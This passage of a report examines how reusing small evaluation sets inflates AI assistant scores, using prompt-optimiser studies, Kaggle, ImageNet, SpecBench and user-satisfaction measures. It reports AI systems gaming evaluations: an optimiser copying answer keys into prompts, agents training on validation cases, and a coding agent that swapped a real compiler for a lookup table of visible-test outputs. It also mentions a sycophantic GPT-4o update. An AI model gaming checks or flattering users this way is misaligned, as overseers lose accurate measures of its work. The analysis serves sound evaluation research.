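In the main run, the optimiser copied training questions word for word into the winning prompts, along with their answers and the addresses of the source pages, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The planning and research prompts together grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. The copied material made up nearly half of the final text (52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the research prompt).

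The validation score and the share of memorised text rose together across the seven versions that the optimiser produced, with a correlation of 0.83. The answer key could explain the inflated score, but the optimiser also added useful rules over the same rounds, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the page supports it. The correlation doesn't show how much of the increase came from the key and how much came from the rules.

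Lumer and colleagues ran the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions, where the key should have helped most. The gain was 0.090, close to the 0.079 on unfamiliar topics and well below 0.202. The half of the questions from topics whose answers were in the key gained 0.089, and the other half gained 0.090. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the agent improved less where the key covered the topic (0.071) than where it did not (0.154). Some entries in the key did not match the dataset's answers.

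The test found no measurable benefit from the key, but it was too small to rule one out. Each comparison of memorised and other training questions used 12 questions a side, with one run per prompt. Across the 500 held-out tasks, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the training questions varied as much, the 95% margin of error on the gain of 0.090 would be about ±0.13, wide enough to include 0.202. The margin for the comparison between the two groups of 12 would be about ±0.26, so it could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

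The key also had little to improve. The original prompt already led to the right answer on about 22 of the 24 training questions, and the winning prompt did no better. Most of the remaining room for improvement was in the citations. The key listed source addresses, but having an address does not ensure that the agent's claim is supported by the page.

### Why the validation score was too high

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection. The optimiser chose the best of several prompts on only 24 tasks, using language-model judges whose verdicts vary, so the winner's score probably included some luck. They argue that a gap caused by memorised text would not have varied so much between runs, and that the key brought no gain even on its own questions. The variation between runs gives their explanation some support, but each run produced a different prompt, and these prompts could have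 contained different amounts of memorised text.

The experiment's design gives a stronger reason why the key could not have caused much of the gap between validation and held-out scores, and this reason does not depend on the small test of 24 questions. The key contained answers to training questions, and the validation questions were about other topics, so even a perfect key to the training set could hardly have raised the validation score.

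Selection could also plausibly produce a gap of this size. With the same spread of 0.32, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. Choosing the best of six equally good revisions would then raise the measured gain by up to about 0.08 on average. The mean gap over the three runs was 0.106, and ordinary sampling error could account for the difference. A larger validation set or repeated scoring would test this explanation directly, but Lumer and colleagues left those experiments for later work.

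Other experiments also show that small validation sets can be unreliable for comparing prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out examples. Giummarra and colleagues tested SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if the score on a separate selection set rises. On a question-answering benchmark, it accepted one edit in 20. That edit raised the selection score, which measures how far an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, from 0.620 to 0.776. But on held-out questions, the model scored 3.22 points lower than with the plain starting prompt. Optimisation sometimes worked well in the same study. With the same model, another optimiser, GEPA, raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 82.8% to 90.4%.

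A separate validation set is supposed to prevent memorisation. *P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA to help train models on mathematics, argues that a prompt that merely contains the answer to a training problem will not improve results on separate development problems, so the optimiser will discard it. But the answer key survived a filter of this kind. The filter accepts or rejects whole prompts, so a useless paragraph can stay if the same prompt also contains useful rules. GEPA's first check, at step 4, also runs on the training tasks that the language model has just read, where a copied answer could help.

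Lumer and colleagues deleted all the memorised material from the winning prompt, kept the general rules and tested the result on 100 held-out tasks. The original prompt scored 0.684, the rules alone 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767, which suggests that the rules supply a little over half of the gain. This estimate is rough because, with only 100 tasks, neither the improvement from the original to the rules nor that from the rules to the full prompt is statistically significant on its own.

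The general rules seem to have depended on detailed feedback. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the feedback GEPA received after each attempt and scored the results on 120 held-out tasks. With separate comments on links, relevance and factual support, the held-out score rose by an average of 0.075. With only a single overall score as feedback, it fell by an average of 0.021, although the validation score rose by 0.040. A single number does not show whether the link was broken or the page was about something else. Coarser scores with detailed comments did about as well as finer ones (0.079), and judging everything three times did not help (0.059).

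Each of these averages comes from only two runs, so the exact figures mean little. The runs with a single score either found no improvement or raised the validation score while lowering the held-out one. In theory, an evaluation score stays accurate for longer when developers learn less about the cases. This experiment suggests that withholding those details has a drawback, since the same details that let an optimiser copy a case can also help it find general improvements.

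### Recoveries, regressions and churn

A rise in the pass rate is the difference between the cases a revision fixes and the cases it breaks. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts them separately. A recovery is a case that failed before the change and passes after it, and a regression is a case that passed before and fails after. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions,

$$\text{net change}=R-G,\qquad \text{churn}=R+G.$$

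The shop's first version failed 30 cases and its last version fails 8. The net improvement of 22 could come from 22 recoveries and no regressions, or from as many as 30 recoveries and 8 regressions. Churn, the total of recoveries and regressions, could thus be anywhere from 22 to 38 with the same 92% pass rate.

The study ran a prompt optimiser for up to three rounds on five benchmarks, with two models answering the questions. In five of nine combinations of benchmark and model, churn on the test set (cases fixed plus cases broken) was at least five times the net change. The largest contrast was on a legal task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence rules. For GPT-4o-mini, the new prompt fixed 8 of 49 test cases and broke 9, so 17 outcomes changed while the total correct fell by one. On a task about removing private details from requests, however, GPT-4.1 Mini had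 ten cases fixed and none broken, so churn equalled the net gain.

Some outcomes change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following cases changed one outcome, while an edited prompt changed ten on the same benchmark. That is only one rerun, and the two prompts had different starting points, but it suggests that most of the ten changes came from the edit.

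Regressions are a particular danger for a team that patches one case at a time. The kettle rule might lead the assistant to offer a new lid to someone whose whole kettle is dangerous. The developers will see and fix this failure if that conversation is among the 100 cases, but otherwise it will reach customers without lowering the pass rate. Repeated testing therefore removes side effects more reliably from the evaluation set than from fresh cases, so enough narrow patches could make the assistant worse overall while its score rises.

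Telling the optimiser which cases it had fixed and broken made outcomes change less often between rounds but did not improve its prompts. An average of 3.1 of the 25 working examples changed outcome per round with this information, compared with 5.2 without it. Test accuracy fell in both conditions, by 5.3 and 5.7 points. The experiment covered one task, with five runs per condition.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt. About two-thirds of the validation gain therefore carried over to test cases, compared with 39% in Lumer and colleagues' main run. This is a little surprising, because the optimiser in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* had more opportunity to memorise. From the second round, it received the validation cases that its last edit had fixed or broken, along with their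 correct answers. But it ran for only three rounds and was instructed not to copy, and the tasks were different, so we can't tell from the two percentages which optimiser overfits more.

A prompt can also overfit without appearing to contain any particular case. For GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay task, the optimiser wrote a general six-step decision procedure that raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, or five more correct answers out of 25. On the test set, it fixed seven cases and broke six, a net gain of one in 49. Reading the prompt would have exposed Lumer and colleagues' answer key, but not this problem.

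### When memorisation raises the score

The experiment mentioned earlier is the clearest demonstration that exposure to the test cases can raise the score on them. It used the hearsay task again, with an earlier version of the optimiser and 64 test cases. The starting prompt got 44 right. After two rounds of optimisation, the score rose to 61 (95.3%) with the test cases as feedback and 47 (73.4%) without them. This was a single run, and it does not distinguish copied answers from rules that happened to suit the 64 cases. Either way, the extra 14 passes are a poor guide to performance on new statements.

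Several differences between the hearsay experiment and the answer-key experiment could explain why exposure helped so much in the first. The hearsay optimiser received the same cases that later determined the score, whereas the answer key covered training questions that were not in the validation set. The hearsay model had 20 failures to fix, while the research agent already answered nearly all of the training questions correctly. A hearsay case needed only a yes or no, which a short hint could supply, but a research report needed sound citations as well as the right answer.

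The shop is more like the hearsay run than the research agent. Its developers read failures from the same 100 cases they use for the score, 30 of which failed at the start, and they know from the written criteria what counts as a pass. A rule that meets those criteria for one conversation will nearly always raise the pass rate, and the developers keep revisions that raise it. The answer key could stay in the research agent's prompts without helping, but a patch usually stays in the shop's prompt only if it fixes a case.

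Some memorised facts help customers too. If a failed case leads the developers to add the return period for mattresses, everyone who asks about returning a mattress benefits. Whether a rule is too narrow depends on how often its situation comes up, and a shop with few products will get the same questions repeatedly. Lumer and colleagues expect optimisers to copy more answers into prompts in narrow domains like this, where copying is more likely to help. They also point out that a copied answer keeps scoring well on the old cases after the fact changes. If the shop shortens its return period and nobody updates the prompt or the case, the assistant will give customers the old period and still pass the test.

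Memorised text that doesn't raise the score is comparatively easy to remove. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had a language model divide long optimised prompts into segments and repeatedly propose segments to delete, looking for shorter prompts that scored at least as well. They could often shorten a prompt substantially without lowering its score, and sometimes the score rose. On the shop's 100 cases, this method would delete an answer key that had no effect, but it would probably keep the kettle rule, because deleting that rule would lower the score by a point.

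## How much overfitting appears when fresh cases are tried

Several large studies have compared reused test sets with fresh data and found little overfitting, although in theory adaptive reuse can make a score worthless, as it does for the contestant who combines random answers. Most of those test sets were far larger than the shop's, and the people who reused them usually learned less about each case.

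### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, normally splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. During the competition, contestants see how each submission scores on the public part. Kaggle uses the private part to determine the winner at the end, so that part can serve as a set of fresh cases. The public score minus the private score is an estimate of the adaptivity gap.

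In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 that were scored by accuracy. In the four of these with the most submissions, public and private scores rose together. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores differed by only about one percentage point. One of the four had 24,263 submissions and just 3,171 public cases, and its best submissions scored slightly higher on the private cases.

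There were some signs of mild overfitting. Large gaps between the two scores were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as you would expect if teams gradually fitted their models to the public cases. But with hundreds of thousands of cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

Five of the 34 competitions had noticeably larger gaps. One was not split properly at random, and another took its roughly 4,000 cases from only seven people. Two had private parts of 209 and 100 cases, and the fifth had a public part of 90 cases. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. With only 90 cases, a public part may happen to be easier than the private part, which would raise everybody's public score.

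The competition with 90 public cases is the closest in size to the shop's evaluation set, but we can learn little from it. The study is good evidence about test sets with thousands of cases but weak evidence about sets with a hundred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, which is 100 times what the shop has.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

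In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures whose test images researchers had reused for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and tested models from across that decade. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

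This looks like the result of ten years of overfitting, but a fall of this kind has three possible sources. Let $S'$ be the new test set and $D'$ the source from which it really came, which may differ slightly from the original source $D$. Then

$$p_S-p_{S'}=(p_S-p_D)+(p_D-p_{D'})+(p_{D'}-p_{S'}).$$

Here $p_S-p_D$ is the adaptivity gap, $p_D-p_{D'}$ is the difference in difficulty between the two sources, and $p_{D'}-p_{S'}$ is luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, luck is unlikely to account for more than about one point. The rest must come from overfitting or harder images, and we can't separate the two using the scores of a single model.

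Recht and colleagues found that newer models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images than older models did. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because researchers had developed the newer models after more rounds of testing on the old images. On CIFAR-10, a model that had scored 93.5% lost 8.3 points, while the best model lost 2.9, falling from 98.4% to 95.5%. On ImageNet, the early neural network AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the top model lost 10.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

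The new images were probably harder. To build ImageNet, researchers had asked paid workers which pictures matched a label and kept those that most workers selected. Recht and colleagues tried several versions of this step. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set when they took the pictures workers had selected most often, and about 12 points lower when they tried to match the selection rates of the original images.

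*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses coins to explain a flaw in that matching step. Suppose you have one pile of coins that always land heads and another of fair coins. You flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that came up heads each time. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails. The winner's curse that affects prompts affected the new pictures in the same way, since some had matched the originals only because the ten or so workers who saw them happened to select them.

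Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers and found that the new pictures were less clear, with an average selection rate of 80.7% against 85.2% for the originals. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Adaptive overfitting may explain part of the remainder, as may other differences between the images.

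The stable ranking doesn't rule out overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the order would be unchanged if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. A harder test also tends to spread good models further apart, which could hide a small amount of overfitting among the newest ones. But the evidence is hard to reconcile with the worst fear, that progress on these benchmarks existed only on the old test images.

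### Why heavy reuse did so little damage

Size is the simplest explanation. The ImageNet set that most researchers reused has 50,000 images. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that researchers could use it to score about 257,000 models, all chosen in advance, with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Size also limits the gain from memorisation. Fixing one image would add only 0.002 points to a researcher's score, whereas the shop gains a full point for each case it patches.

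The models also tended to get the same images right and wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their results. All 66 models got the same 27.8% of images right and the same 4.7% wrong. Taking this similarity into account raises the number of models that researchers can safely test about fourfold.

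Similarity would protect the shop less than these figures suggest. Successive versions of its prompt may agree on 99 cases out of 100, but the remaining case may be the kettle conversation that the developers have just patched. After 22 such steps, the pass rate is 92%. Mania and colleagues themselves point out that two models can agree on 85% of images and still differ by 15 points in accuracy.

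Another explanation is that a short prompt has little room for information about particular cases. There are only so many short, natural prompts, so an optimiser has few chances to find one that fits the cases by accident. Suppose that a language model which has not seen the cases would write the prompt $w$ with probability $P(w)$. A standard result, known as a PAC-Bayes bound, then gives, with confidence $1-\delta$,

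$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{error on the }n\text{ cases}+\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(w)+\ln (n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A long or peculiar prompt has a larger margin than an obvious one because its probability is lower.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a related formula to prompts for detecting hate speech, using only 150 to 300 examples. Their best guarantee, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", was a true error of at most 46.8%. The prompt's measured error on test data was 11.2%. Getting a guarantee below 100% from so few examples is an achievement, but this one is too loose to be useful in practice.

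When the prompt was optimised for accuracy alone, the result was a 30-word question that listed characteristics such as race and religion. Its error was 8.7% on the examples used to tune it and 14.1% on test data. The formula's upper bound on its error was 163%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. The theory predicts this pattern, but the confidence intervals for all the prompts' test errors overlap.

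The same reasoning gives the shop almost no protection. The 30-word question had a log-probability of about −83, or nearly −3 per word. If the text the shop's developers add is equally unpredictable, about 60 added words are enough to make the bound above meaningless for 100 cases, and forty revisions could easily add several hundred.

### Agents that see only a score

Short descriptions may also explain why AI agents can test hundreds of models on one dataset without overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, asked agents based on Claude Opus to do machine learning research on eight datasets. An agent wrote training code, trained a model, received its score on a validation set and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. Validation scores stayed close to scores on held-out data for all eight.

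The researchers then had another agent summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but not the original code or the validation set. At 38 of 41 stages, it came within 5% of the original result or beat it. The strategies were therefore mostly combinations of familiar techniques that another agent could reconstruct from a few words. Such a short summary could have contained very little information about individual validation cases.

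The agents did as well or slightly better on held-out data when they were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best, rather than its exact score.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation cases themselves and telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". The validation result was now more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 stages, often because agents had trained directly on the validation cases. At all 38 of these stages, a fresh agent working from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation result.

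The agents in this experiment had more access and a more aggressive instruction, and for several tasks the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The experiment therefore does not isolate the harm from access alone.

### Results from smaller searches

The effect can be small on average but larger for some teams. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed many automated searches for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a model. They checked whether each search had ended on a setting that was truly worse than one it had previously ranked best. This is a different problem from an inflated score, because a team can overestimate its final version and still have picked the right one.

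In about 60% of searches there was no such loss. In about 10%, the loss was larger than the search's whole gain, so the developer would have done better to keep the initial setting. These figures exclude searches that found almost no real improvement. The results also varied considerably between collections of searches, and Schneider and colleagues are most concerned about small datasets. For the shop, such a loss would mean that revision 25 served customers better than revision 40, although revision 40 passed more cases.

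*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) found no noticeable gap with sets almost as small as the shop's. Murin used language models to extract information from hospital discharge summaries, including 17 items that the model had to mark as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin wrote three versions of the prompt and measured how closely their answers agreed using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.70 both on the 150 notes used to refine the prompts and on 150 notes held back for a single final check.

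This is encouraging, but the test was mild, because the optimiser ran for only two rounds and changed only one of the three prompts. On the refinement notes, it cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. A median over all the items could hide a smaller improvement on the targeted items in the held-out notes. Kappa also measures whether the prompts agree, not whether they are right, and all three can make the same mistake.

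### Coding agents and hidden tests

The largest gaps in recent work come from programming. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines of code, for a parser for a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which the agent could run as often as its budget allowed. Zhao and colleagues then ran an average of 93 hidden tests on the finished program.

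The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For example, separate visible tests check whether a database program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may combine all three in a single query. The specification requires such combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Gaps were larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide, though, because the fitted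 trend explains about a fifth of the variation.

The gap persisted through longer searches, and in several settings it grew in the later steps, especially among the worst runs. An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found a clearer trend when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents measured each piece of code in isolation, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks with an improvement in isolation exceeded the share with an improvement in full training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

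In one run, the agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher.

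### Gaming the tests or failing to connect the parts

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to represent. The lookup table clearly fits, but an agent could also pass the visible tests honestly and fail the hidden ones because it can't make the parts of a large program work together well enough.

Much of their evidence fits this second explanation better. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although all of them scored about the same on the visible tests. The researchers found few deliberate exploits in the programs. The most common fault was that an agent had built each feature separately. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues accept that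 this was not deliberate.

They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. This should have closed the gap if the agents could connect the parts but had no incentive to do so. It reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Apparently some agents had lacked feedback on whether the parts worked together, while others weren't able to connect them.

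Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under human supervision, without using SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nobody had tuned it to the visible tests, so adaptive reuse of those tests cannot explain the gap. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, which the compiler's own development tests had never included. About half of the hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used, so the gap might well have been larger with entirely unfamiliar tests.

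SpecBench's hidden tests are deliberately different in kind from the visible ones, so the gap between them is not an adaptivity gap. Measuring adaptive overfitting would require new tests of single features. The lookup table would fail those too, but the badly connected database would probably pass most of them. Without such tests, it is reasonable to conclude that memorisation causes some of the most extreme gaps and poor integration causes many of the others.

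How long these numbers will hold also depends on the agents' abilities. Codex ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since surpassed both. If poor integration is the main cause, the gaps should shrink as models improve, although even the strongest models in the study still showed a gap.

For a support assistant, the equivalent of a hidden test would be a single message from a customer who wants to return one item, exchange another and change the delivery address. The assistant might handle each request correctly on its own but fail when they are combined. That would be a real weakness, but rewriting the prompt less often would not prevent it.

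### What determines the size of the gap

Inflation from luck falls only slowly as cases are added, but inflation from a fixed number of memorised cases falls in direct proportion. With 1,000 cases, the shop's same 22 narrow rules would add 2.2 points to the pass rate instead of 22.

The kind of revision can matter more than the number of revisions. A developer can control the answer to one test case by writing a sentence about it, such as one about cracked kettle lids. Kaggle contestants mostly trained their models on separate data and could not easily control individual answers, so their tens of thousands of submissions did little harm.

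Detailed feedback makes such narrow revisions possible, and the shop's developers have plenty of it. The similarity between their 40 prompts limits overfitting by luck but does little to prevent overfitting through deliberate patches.

The shop therefore has few cases, narrow revisions and detailed feedback, and the reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet are a poor guide to its situation. The nearest comparison is with the prompt optimisers described earlier, where between 39% and about two-thirds of the validation gain carried over to new cases. At those rates, roughly 9 to 14 of the shop's 22 extra passes would reflect real improvement, and the released version would have an adaptivity gap of about 8 to 13 points. This is a rough guess, because the gap could be smaller if the shop's developers wrote more general rules than an optimiser does, or larger because they made many more revisions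 than those optimisers did and read the cases that produce the score.

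## What user satisfaction measures can detect

If roughly 9 to 14 of the shop's 22 extra passes reflect real improvement, its customers are getting better help than before, and that should appear in user outcomes. Yet the shop's satisfaction rate has stayed at about 80%. To interpret that number, the shop needs to know who answers its survey and how large a change the survey could detect.

### Ratings and thumbs

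A rating at the end of a conversation records how a user felt at that moment, but most users don't give one. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) reports on an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and household jobs, then asked them for a score from 1 to 5. Users rated 16.7% of about 30,000 conversations. The scores clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people answered mainly after a very good or very bad experience.

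Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons usually get even fewer responses, because users have to interrupt what they are doing to press them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used a coding assistant. The developers used the buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. Response rates can be much higher in small trials, because people who join a trial are more willing to give feedback than ordinary customers are. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations.

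A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose that 79.5% of the shop's customers are satisfied. The survey will show 66% if dissatisfied customers are twice as likely to answer, and 89% if satisfied customers are. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct either figure.

Whether user feedback skews negative or positive depends on the product. Anthropic warns that user feedback is self-selected and skews towards severe problems. Positive feedback appeared in only 1.25% of the user messages studied in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because people tend to end the conversation once they have what they want. But most of the ratings Ferreira and colleagues collected were positive.

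A sincere rating can also fail to reflect the quality of the help. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators read 100 rated conversations and judge how satisfied the user would have been. The annotators agreed with each other on whether a conversation was positive or negative 80% of the time, and with the users 61% of the time.

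Ferreira and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the annotators' stricter standards, because the annotators' scores averaged 2.7 and the users' averaged 3.4. But the sample contained 20 conversations at each user score from 1 to 5, so the users' average within it must have been 3.0. Strictness therefore explains less of the disagreement than the two averages suggest.

The shop's survey also comes too early to catch some mistakes. If the assistant promises a refund that the shop's rules don't allow, the customer may leave a good rating and discover the mistake a week later.

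### Completed tasks, return visits and escalations

The shop can avoid the problem of missing answers by using its own records, which cover every customer. It could count how often a refund went through or a replacement was sent. Task completion is somewhat related to satisfaction. The Alexa users who finished a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05. But no single behaviour predicted the rating well. The best predictor, how far the user got through the task, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the rating.

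Completion is also hard to define for a support assistant. A customer who asks whether a coat is waterproof has no task to complete, and a ticket marked "resolved" may belong to someone who gave up.

Repeat use means different things for different products. A developer who keeps returning to a coding assistant probably finds it useful, but a customer who contacts a shop again about the same order probably didn't get the problem solved the first time. Whether that customer buys anything else depends largely on the shop's goods and prices. Even for a coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.15) between the sentiment of developers' messages over four weeks, as scored by a language model, and whether those developers used the assistant in the next four weeks.

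The shop could also track the escalation rate, the share of conversations that the assistant passes to a human. A lower rate might mean that the assistant is solving more problems, or that customers can no longer find how to reach a person. Some conversations should be escalated, such as those about suspected fraud, so a better assistant might escalate more often.

### Trends and A/B tests

The shop has compared satisfaction before and after its 40 revisions, but other things besides the prompt could have changed over that time. Parcels arrive late before Christmas, and a customer with a late parcel may be unhappy however well the assistant explains the delay. If the shop adds a web page for simple returns, the assistant is left with harder questions. Customers may also come to expect more of the assistant. Satisfaction can also rise for reasons unrelated to the prompt, such as a more generous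 refund policy.

A change in who answers a satisfaction survey could hide even a large improvement. Suppose actual satisfaction rose from 79.5% to 87.2%, and satisfied and dissatisfied customers were at first equally likely to respond. If dissatisfied customers then became 1.75 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the survey would still show about 80%.

If the shop ran an A/B test of the old and new prompts, late parcels and refund policies would affect both randomly assigned groups about equally, and any difference beyond chance would come from the prompt. But the ratings would still leave out customers who don't answer the survey. If the new prompt annoys some customers so much that they leave before the question appears, the remaining ratings will overstate satisfaction with it. Comparing the two groups' response rates and completed refunds could help reveal this.

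Anthropic notes that A/B tests take days or weeks and need enough traffic. The shop can calculate how much traffic it needs.

### How many ratings a test needs

Suppose that 90% of well-served customers are satisfied, and 55% of badly served ones. The second figure is above zero because some customers don't notice a mistake or give credit for politeness, and the first is below 100% because good service sometimes means explaining that a refund is impossible. If the assistant serves a fraction $p$ of customers well, where $p$ is its true pass rate, the satisfaction rate is

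$$s=0.90\,p+0.55\,(1-p)=0.55+0.35\,p.$$

A true pass rate of 70% gives 79.5% satisfaction, close to what the shop observed at the start. Each further point of true pass rate adds only 0.35 points to satisfaction, because most customers would have given the same answer either way. If the whole 22-point gain were real, it would raise satisfaction by 7.7 points, to 87.2%.

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the satisfaction rates of the old and new versions. The number of ratings needed for each version is approximately

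$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)\big]}{(s_2-s_1)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. The $z$ values are standard normal quantiles. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, these quantiles are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared term is about 7.85.

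| Real gain in pass rate | Gain in satisfaction | Ratings needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 7.7 points | about 360 |
| 14 points | 4.9 points | about 960 |
| 9 points | 3.2 points | about 2,400 |
| 3 points | 1.1 points | about 23,000 |

The number of ratings needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. A 3-point gain is about a seventh the size of a 22-point gain, but detecting it takes more than 60 times as many ratings.

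Few customers leave ratings, so the shop needs many more conversations than ratings. At the Alexa assistant's response rate of 16.7%, it would need about 2,200 conversations per version to detect a real gain of 22 points, and about 138,000 to detect a gain of 3. If only 2% of conversations produced a rating, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Google's coding assistant, it would need 18,000 for the larger gain and more than a million for the smaller.

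These estimates depend heavily on the assumed satisfaction rates of 90% and 55%, which imply a correlation of about 0.4 between good service and satisfaction. The correlation between the annotators' verdicts and the Alexa users' ratings was 0.24. If the shop's correlation were that low and the starting rates were the same, each extra point of true pass rate would add about 0.21 points of satisfaction. Detecting a 22-point gain in the true pass rate would then take about 1,100 ratings per version, three times as many as in the table.

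Real effects on users can be much smaller than any of these. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an A/B test at Netflix. A language model wrote short explanations of why a member might like a recommended title, and another model checked them against criteria that human experts had set. For five weeks, the test compared members who saw the explanations in the mobile app with members who saw none, with tens of millions of people taking part.

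Viewing of titles new to the member rose by 0.2%, and browsing sessions that ended with something to watch rose by 0.3%. Both changes were statistically significant. They are relative changes, so a 0.3% rise would move a rate from 50% to 50.15%. Detecting a relative rise of 0.3% in the shop's satisfaction rate would require about 450,000 ratings per version.

That was the effect of introducing the whole feature, and rewording explanations that members already saw would probably have had a smaller effect. Kong and colleagues published only the measures they considered most relevant. If the results influenced that choice, even these small lifts would be somewhat overestimated because of the winner's curse. They regard good offline scores as necessary for a useful feature but not sufficient, because an explanation can meet every criterion without helping anybody find something to watch.

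### The update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Even a test with many ratings can mislead, because satisfaction is a proxy, something measured in place of what matters. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which were run without real users. OpenAI then tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers had found its behaviour slightly "off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on 25 April.

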